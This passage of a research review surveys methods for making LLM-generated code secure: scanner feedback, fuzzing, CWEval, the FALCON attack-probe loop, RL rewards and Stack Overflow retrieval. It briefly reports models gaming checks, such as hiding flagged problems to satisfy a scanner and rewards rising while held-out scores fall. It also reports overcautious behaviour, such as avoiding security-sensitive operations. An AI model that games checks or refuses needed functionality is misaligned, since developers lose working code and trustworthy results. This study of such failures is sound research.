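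Some of those failures may be less serious than they sound. In one published SecEvalPlus task, a function has to list the files in a directory. The insecure version puts the directory's name into a system command, where an attacker could add other commands. The task's tests also require an error if the name is empty or the directory doesn't exist. If checks like these count towards security, some programs fail without having an exploitable weakness, and a scanner would be right not to flag them.

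BaxBench gives a fairer test of the warnings because its attacks either succeed or fail. Attacks succeeded against 41.0% of all DeepSeek's working applications and 38.6% of the ones a scanner had flagged, so a warning did not help predict whether an attack would work.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared the results of two scanners with human-checked labels for 1,080 pieces of generated code. Semgrep was right about 65% of them and CodeQL about 61%. Since 61% of the code was secure, labeling everything secure would have been about as accurate as using CodeQL. Limited coverage explains some of the errors. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found that CodeQL covers only some of the weaknesses in MITRE's Top 25.

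### Warnings that contradict the task

BaxBench requires the model to make its server listen on the address 0.0.0.0, so that it accepts connections from other machines, because the test software connects from outside the container. Semgrep has a rule against this setting because it can expose a server meant to be private.

With Steering, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases where the application had worked without guidance, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first. The server then typically accepted connections only from inside its own container, and every functional test failed.

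With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that attackers could exploit also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but mostly because the attacks couldn't reach the server. Looking only at the attack results would therefore give the false impression that Steering had made the code safer. FDSP rewrote the same setting so consistently that only 2.4% of DeepSeek's applications worked.

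The study's breakdown of outcomes understates this damage because it labels a case "did nothing" if the unguided program was already secure, even if the guided one no longer works. Over three runs of BaxBench, DeepSeek produced about 45 fewer working applications with Steering, but the breakdown counts only 32 broken cases for that model across all three benchmarks.

Lunghi and colleagues point out that human programmers tend to ignore false alarms, which at least leaves the code intact. The models can ignore them too, but not reliably. Many RiskyPy tasks ask for a program that fetches a web address supplied by the user, and Semgrep flags that behaviour. DeepSeek kept it in 53.4% of those cases.

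### Fixes that are too hard for the model

Some warnings are easy to fix. For example, Python's standard tools for reading XML are vulnerable to certain attacks, but a safer package can replace them with few other changes to the code. With Steering, DeepSeek solved 30 of 99 such cases and broke 2, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 9 and broke 6.

Other warnings require the model to redesign part of the program. A calculator might use `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, to work out what the user types. This is dangerous because the user can type harmful code instead of arithmetic. To replace `eval`, the model has to write its own code to read and calculate expressions. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases and broke none. Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23, often because it removed the dangerous call without building a working replacement.

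On RiskyPy, Steering broke the program in 21.2% of cases with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 16.9% with the Qwen2.5 model five times its size, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek is also newer and comes from a different developer, so the study can't show which difference explains its lower rate. The cases include repeated runs of the same tasks, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of separate tasks would be.

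### Programs that satisfy the scanner

Guiding a model with a scanner nearly always improves the code's results on that scanner. In the twelve RiskyPy comparisons described at the start, however, an independent judge confirmed significant gains only for FDSP and Steering with DeepSeek.

Broken programs explain part of the difference between the scanners' results and the judge's. When Lunghi and colleagues ran FDSP with Semgrep in place of Bandit on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the share of flagged programs fell from 74.0% to 1.4%, but 52% of the programs had no warnings and didn't work. In 8.6% to 12.1% of the RiskyPy cases where Steering had intervened, depending on the model, the program worked and the warning disappeared, but the judge still found a weakness. In some of these cases the model had only hidden the problem, and in others the program had another weakness that the scanner never flagged.

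Checking the result with a second scanner doesn't fully solve this. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues had two small models repair finished RiskyPy programs using Bandit's report. The share of programs that passed Bandit rose from 9.9% to 52.5% for one model and from 5.0% to 59.4% for the other, while the share that worked roughly halved. They used Semgrep as an independent check, and its results also showed a security gain. But Lunghi and colleagues note that Bandit and Semgrep share rules for the most common patterns in these tasks, so a change that passes one will often pass the other.

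A developer could avoid some of these failures by choosing which warnings reach the model. Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted Steering, few enough to review by hand. The developer could keep the rules that have a simple local fix, such as replacing the XML parser, and drop any that conflict with how the software has to run. Lunghi and colleagues also suggest requiring the model to either fix the problem or explain, from the specification, why the program needs the flagged behaviour. They haven't tested this, and a model that wrote a weakness may also be good at justifying it.

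## Does attacking a draft and reporting the result make the next draft safer?

Attacking a draft and showing the model the result makes the next draft much safer when the program is short. In an October 2026 test, five rounds raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure from 61.34% to 86.55%. In large existing projects, the same method added only three to five percentage points.

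A successful attack is better evidence of a vulnerability than a scanner's warning because the program has done something unsafe. But if an attack fails, that is much weaker evidence that the program is safe, since a different attack might have worked.

### Fuzzing for crashes

The oldest way to automate attacks is fuzzing, which mainly finds crashes. In languages such as C, a program can read the wrong part of memory without crashing, so testers often add a sanitizer, which stops the program when it misuses memory.

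*AutoSafeCoder* (Nunez, Jha and colleagues, 2024) makes fuzzing part of a repair loop. One copy of GPT-4o writes a Python program, a second reviews it for weaknesses, and a third suggests test inputs. Software then varies those inputs 150 times, runs the program in a sandbox, and reports any crash to the first copy. On 121 security-related tasks, the scanner Bandit flagged 59 of the programs GPT-4o wrote alone and 44 of AutoSafeCoder's.

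Fuzzing probably contributed little to that improvement. The fuzzer tested 65 programs and found crashes in five, all of which the model fixed. Most of the repairs came from the reviewer. The paper calls it a static analyzer, but *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) points out that it is itself a language model. On HumanEval, AutoSafeCoder's pass@1 was 87.80%, compared with 90.85% for GPT-4o alone, which means it solved five fewer of the 164 tasks.

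Yang, Inani and colleagues (2026), in *SAFuzz*, tried to use fuzzing time more efficiently. A model reads the problem statement and writes a harness, a small program that feeds the code under test inputs within the problem's stated limits. The harness checks for crashes, runs that take too long, numbers that overflow, and different answers to the same input. A classifier estimates how likely each program is to contain a bug. SAFuzz skips the lowest-risk programs and divides the available time among the others in proportion to their risk.

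The test set had 576 solutions to algorithm problems, 336 of them buggy, partly because half of the prompts deliberately encouraged mistakes.

| Method | Bugs found | Share of all bugs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fuzzing time for every program | 245 | 72.9% | 336.5 |
| GreenFuzz, an earlier selective fuzzer | 232 | 69.1% | 242.9 |
| SAFuzz | 226 | 67.3% | 141.3 |
| Unit tests written by a model | 163 | 48.6% | 68.6 |
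| Unit tests, then SAFuzz | 267 | 79.5% | 148.1 |

SAFuzz saved a lot of time but missed a few more bugs. It skipped 231 programs, of which 198 were clean and 33 had bugs. The paper's headline precision of 85.7% is the share of skipped programs that were clean. Combining SAFuzz with unit tests worked best because the tests check for wrong answers, which a fuzzer can't detect unless they come with a symptom such as a crash.

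SAFuzz finds bugs but doesn't repair them. Its tasks are also unlike the attacks in the rest of this report. A slow algorithm can let an attacker overload a server, but the benchmark includes nothing like password theft or database command injection.

### CWEval: watching for unsafe behaviour

A test has to define unsafe behaviour to detect attacks that don't cause a crash. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does this for 119 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 CWE types. Each task describes a function without mentioning security. Functional tests check the function's output, and security tests run it on hostile input and check, for example, how long it takes, whether it misuses memory, and whether it changes data it shouldn't.

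Every task comes with two reference programs, one that passes all the tests and one that passes only the functional tests. This shows that a secure solution exists and that the security tests can distinguish it from an insecure one.

CWEval avoids static analysis because small changes in how code is written can defeat it. In the paper's example, a CodeQL rule for checking web addresses catches two insecure functions, misses two others that differ only slightly, and flags a secure one.

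SafeCoder, the training method for secure code, did well on both functionality and security in earlier evaluations, which measured them on separate tasks. On CWEval, however, it cut CodeLlama-7B's functional-and-secure rate from 13.76% to 7.37%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive operations instead of doing them safely.

CWEval can also estimate the chance of getting at least one functional and secure program in *k* attempts. If a model writes *n* programs for a task and *c* of them pass every test, the estimate for that task is:

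$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 50 of 100 programs are good, this gives 50% for one attempt and about 75% for two. Averaged over all tasks, GPT-4o scored 50.21% for one attempt and 70.70% for 50 attempts. It could therefore write a secure solution to many tasks it usually got wrong, so feedback could help it reach those solutions.

Newer models still write code that works but is insecure. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, ran CWEval on 32 models. For the newest flagship models from seven developers, between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of all programs worked but were insecure. Nearly every model wrote code that failed to remove line breaks from text before logging it, which lets an attacker forge log entries. CWEval has been public since January 2025, so some models may have trained on its tasks, which would make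 these percentages too low.

### FALCON: attack first, judge afterwards

CWEval's authors wrote its security tests by hand, but a developer who asks for new code has no such tests. FALCON, the repair method from Le and colleagues, has a model invent the attacks. It works as follows:

1. The software lists the functions, methods and classes that the draft adds or changes.
2. For each of these targets, an attacking model writes up to ten probes. A probe is a script that calls the target with hostile input, or in a hostile environment, and records what happens. It doesn't state the right answer or decide whether the target is secure.
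3. The software reads each probe and discards any that would fake a result, for example by replacing the target with its own version.
4. It runs the remaining probes in a sandbox and checks the execution traces to confirm that the target ran and caused the recorded behaviour.
5. It judges each remaining trace in up to three stages.
6. If a trace shows a violation, the coding model receives the probe, the trace and the reason, and revises the program. This continues until no probe finds a violation or the limit of five rounds is reached.

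The first stage of judging checks for crashes caused by memory errors. The second applies 21 fixed detectors, each for the visible effect of a particular kind of attack. A simple rule then clears traces in which nothing suspicious happened, and a language model judges those still unresolved. The model receives the trace and the task description but not the source code.

For the surname lookup, a probe could supply a surname that contains an apostrophe, some SQL and a distinctive marker. The SQL detector then checks whether the marker appears in the text of the command sent to the database, so nobody has to specify which customers the lookup should return. If the marker is there, the program has inserted the surname into the command, and the detector reports an injection. A parameterised query sends the surname separately, so the detector reports nothing.

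The checks in steps 3 and 4 are necessary because a bad probe can make secure code look insecure. A probe might open a secret file itself, print the contents, and report that the target leaked them. The coding model would then try to repair code that was already safe. The checks rejected 11.39% of the 24,515 probes that models wrote for SusVibes tasks, mostly after the probes had run.

FALCON combines the results into one verdict on the draft:

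$$V=\begin{cases}\text{insecure} & \text{if at least one valid trace shows a violation}\\ \text{secure} & \text{if there are valid traces and none shows a violation}\\ \text{no evidence} & \text{if there are no valid traces}\end{cases}$$

The third verdict prevents a draft from passing just because every attack on it was defective. But "secure" still means only that none of FALCON's probes succeeded against the program.

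### Why a trace is easier to judge than source code

A model that judges a program from its source code has to predict how the program would respond to every possible input, while a trace shows how it responded to one input. Le and colleagues tested how much traces help by running programs on CWEval's own test inputs, for which the right verdict was known.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Violations missed | False alarms |
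|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, reading source code | 56.68% | 66.42% | 17.95% |
| GPT-5.2, reading source code | 61.16% | 28.05% | 50.43% |
| GPT-5.2, reading traces | 87.99% | 0.18% | 23.92% |
| Crash check and detectors | 97.54% | 2.62% | 2.33% |
| All three stages, with GPT-5 mini | 98.68% | 0.17% | 2.73% |

GPT-5.2 was much more accurate with traces, but it still raised a false alarm on nearly a quarter of the safe ones. The crash check and fixed detectors did better without using a language model. Adding GPT-5 mini for the unresolved traces mainly reduced missed violations. Having GPT-5.2 judge source code cost about 14 times as much as running the three-stage system with the same model, mainly because the crash check and detectors incur no model fees and leave few traces for the model to judge.

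This comparison leaves out the hardest part, finding an attack that works. Human experts designed CWEval's inputs to expose each weakness, so the trace judge received the results of well-chosen attacks. In practice, the attacking model has to come up with the attacks itself.

A separate experiment measured this by having GPT-5.4 attack code it had written for the same tasks. It found a violation in 20.17% of the programs with one probe per task, and in 40.34% when asked for 10 to 20. A weaker attacker, GPT-OSS-20B, leveled off at 16.81%. Telling GPT-5.4 which weakness to look for didn't help, and naming a wrong one made it noticeably less successful.

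### Four kinds of feedback

Le and colleagues tested whether attacks give better feedback than other methods by having GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, write and revise programs for CWEval over five rounds. They compared four sources of feedback: FALCON, CodeQL's warnings, a model judging the source code, and a model writing ordinary security tests with expected answers. None of these had access to CWEval's tests, which the researchers used only for scoring.

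The second column below shows the rise in the share of programs found secure by each method's own checks. The third shows the change in the functional-and-secure rate on CWEval's held-out tests. Both are in percentage points.

| Feedback | Change by its own verdicts | Change on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Model judging source code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
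| Tests written by the attacker | +11.8 | −1.7 |

FALCON's gain is 30 tasks out of 119, far too many to attribute to luck. The loss with attacker-written tests is only two tasks, so those tests may have had no real effect. CodeQL was the only method whose reported improvement wasn't inflated, although scanner feedback produced misleading gains in the RiskyPy experiments described earlier.

The net change for the source-code judge was zero because large gains and losses cancelled out. By the last round, the model had solved six more Python tasks but four fewer in C++ and two fewer in Go. This feedback can evidently help in some languages, but a developer would need an independent test to know which.

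Attacker-written tests probably failed because their expected answers were often wrong, a problem that also made self-written functional tests unreliable. FALCON's probes avoid this problem because they contain no expected answers. Tests with correct answers are more useful. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had models revise drafts that had failed security tests. The researchers had checked these tests against known secure and insecure programs. With structured failure reports, the models repaired 80 drafts and broke none. With raw error logs, they repaired 83 and broke three, so the format hardly mattered.

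FALCON also worked with other models. It raised GPT-5.4 nano's score on CWEval from 52.9% to 77.3%, which is higher than the score of the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 without repair. On SecCodeBench-V2, a newer benchmark based mostly on real vulnerabilities, three GPT-5.4 models gained 22.5 to 24.0 points. The programs generally worked as well as before or better, unlike those in the self-criticism test by Patir and colleagues.

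CWEval may suit FALCON particularly well because the benchmark's tasks and FALCON's detectors are both based on the CWE catalogue. The detectors include one for forged log entries and one for line breaks in web headers, the two weaknesses that nearly every model leaves in its CWEval programs. Le and colleagues report that they didn't use benchmark results to choose or adjust the detectors, but an unusual weakness would still be harder for FALCON to catch.

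### Why the gains are smaller in large projects

In the SusVibes benchmark, agents add features to existing Python projects. Le and colleagues added FALCON to three coding agents, each run with four models, and had it attack every patch before the patch was accepted. The table shows the share of tasks that met the benchmark's security criterion, averaged over the three agents.

| Model | Without FALCON | With FALCON |
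|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12.36% | 17.20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.25% | 25.27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.00% | 22.22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.79% | 24.91% |

All four models improved, and the share of tasks with working code also rose slightly. But GPT-5.4's gain of five percentage points is only about nine of the 186 tasks, and about three-quarters still failed the security criterion.

One likely reason is the amount of code involved. A reference solution averages 10 lines on CWEval and 172 on SusVibes, where it may span several files. FALCON attacks each changed function, but an exploit may need several functions to run in the right order, with the right user logged in. The size of the surrounding project probably doesn't explain the difference by itself, because SecCodeBench-V2 also supplies a project and FALCON's gains there were large. Each SecCodeBench-V2 task, however, changes only one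 function.

SusVibes also covers a wider range of weaknesses, with 77 CWE types compared with 33 for FALCON's detectors. For example, FALCON would probably miss the insecure Django password check described earlier, which an attacker exploits by timing login attempts. None of its 21 detectors looks for a difference in timing, and its instructions forbid probes that depend on the clock, presumably to keep the results repeatable. The model that judges unresolved traces is unlikely to detect a delay that no probe measures.

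Some weaknesses may start in code the agent didn't change. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) studies how insecure code in a project affects what an agent adds to it. If an agent copies an unsafe pattern from a neighbouring file, FALCON can attack the copy but not the original, and the agent may treat the pattern as the project's normal style.

In large projects, passing tests is weak evidence that a patch is correct, even when security isn't the issue. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a study in which 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed tests written by a model, but 50 of those failed the benchmark's withheld tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of the 176 patches that passed the model-written tests failed the withheld ones.

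### Using attacks as a training reward

Repair has to be repeated for every program, whereas training could teach a model to write safer code the first time. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each program's reward was:

$$r=0.5\,r_{\text{func}}+0.5\,r_{\text{sec}}$$

Here $r_{\text{func}}$ is the share of unit tests passed. With FALCON, $r_{\text{sec}}$ is 0 if the crash check or a detector finds a violation, and 1 otherwise. It excludes the language-model judge's verdicts because repeated false alarms would teach the model to write overcautious code.

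They compared this reward with REAL, which uses static analysis, and SecCodePRM, a model trained to score the security of code. The table shows how often the code was both functional and secure on 164 held-out tasks.

| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.46% | 54.50% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.01% | 56.89% |
| FALCON | 49.27% | 68.70% |
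| FALCON and REAL | 57.25% | 70.87% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95% | 77.26% |

With REAL or SecCodePRM alone, the 3B model's reward kept rising while its held-out score eventually fell, another example of Goodhart's law. Combining those two didn't help, but combining either with FALCON worked better than FALCON alone. Perhaps a reward based on the code's text can detect problems that no probe triggers, while the attacks make it harder to earn the reward with superficial changes.

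Under this formula, a program that does nothing scores 0.5, the same as one that passes every unit test but has a weakness. The model still has a reason to improve, since code that works and withstands the attacks scores 1. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) addresses a similar problem. It penalises programs whose length differs greatly from that of the original model's output, partly because an empty program would always count as safe.

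FALCON also reused the same attacks, written once by a small model, Qwen3-8B, for all 50 passes through the training tasks. A model trained this way could learn to resist only those attacks. The held-out scores suggest that it learned more than that, but new attacks during training would be a stronger test.

A security reward can teach a model only if the check behind it sometimes finds a problem. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) included Bandit's warnings in its reward, but Bandit flagged nothing in the small evaluation, so the results don't show whether that part of the reward made the code safer.

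### Advice from other programmers

A successful attack shows a model what went wrong but not necessarily how to fix it. *Inference-Time Safety for Code LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Revision* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2026) introduces SOSecure, which takes advice from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. After a model writes a draft, SOSecure searches for answers and comments that discuss security and contain similar code. It gives the model the five closest matches, and the model can then revise the draft or leave it unchanged.

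The search matches exact words instead of general meaning, because many warnings concern a particular function or setting. For example, if a draft runs system commands with `shell=True`, the search finds a comment explaining how attackers can abuse that setting.

Mukherjee and Hellendoorn tested this with GPT-4 on code that scanners had flagged. The table shows the share of the original warnings that disappeared.

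| Code from | No advice | Name of the weakness | SOSecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALLM, security-related prompts | 49.1% | 58.5% | 71.7% |
| LLMSecEval, security-related prompts | 56.5% | 69.6% | 91.3% |
| LMSys, real conversations with chatbots | 37.5% | 45.8% | 96.7% |

Explanations from other programmers helped more than the name of the weakness, and on the LMSys programs they also helped far more than asking GPT-4 to review its own code (41.2%). A comparison is necessary because many warnings disappeared even when the model got no security advice, as the first column shows.

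These results aren't comparable with FALCON's. The researchers used CodeQL and Bandit both to select the programs and to check the repairs, so weaknesses that these tools can't detect didn't count. Many of the tools' warnings also concern functions and settings that people discuss on Stack Overflow, which favours SOSecure. The researchers didn't run systematic functional tests, but they checked ten revised programs from each collection by hand and found that the revisions hadn't broken any of them.

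Human advice can also go out of date. Some Stack Overflow discussions recommended settings for encrypted connections that were acceptable at the time but are now obsolete, and in those cases SOSecure only partly fixed the code. Attacking the code would avoid this problem, though someone still has to think of the attack. An attack could show that a weakness is real and Stack Overflow could then provide a repair, but neither paper tests this combination.

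### Attacks that nobody tried

A draft that passes every attack test produces no feedback, even if it is insecure. Liang and colleagues measured how often this limits repair by dividing their tests into visible and hidden kinds of attack. On a set of CodeGuard+ tasks, only 21 of 110 drafts failed a visible test and were revised. Four of those 21 became both functional and secure as a result. Some of the drafts that passed every visible test failed a hidden one.

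A repair may also block one attack and leave a similar one open. In 2016 the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library, fixed a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside the permitted folder. Their fix checked whether each file's path started with that folder's path. This blocked the reported attack but still accepted a neighbouring folder whose name began with the permitted folder's name. A second fix closed this gap more than nine years later.

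Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, use this example to argue that every patch should itself be attacked. Their system attacks each patched program again and keeps every successful attack as a test for later patches. In 41% of runs on 101 known vulnerabilities, it found another successful attack after a patch had blocked the first. On held-out attacks that the official fixes block, the final patches stopped 84.7%, compared with 78.1% for patches that Claude Code wrote in one pass.

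More attacks also take more time. Wienczkowski (2026) notes in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* that fuzzing and other dynamic tests are hard to fit into the short checks that companies run whenever a programmer changes the code. On SusVibes, FALCON's attackers wrote an average of about 22 probes per task, and each had to run separately before the software restored the project's files.

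Later rounds usually help less than early ones. In the GPT-5.4 mini test on CWEval, the first revision raised the number of functional and secure programs from 73 to 97 out of 119, and the next three revisions added only six more.
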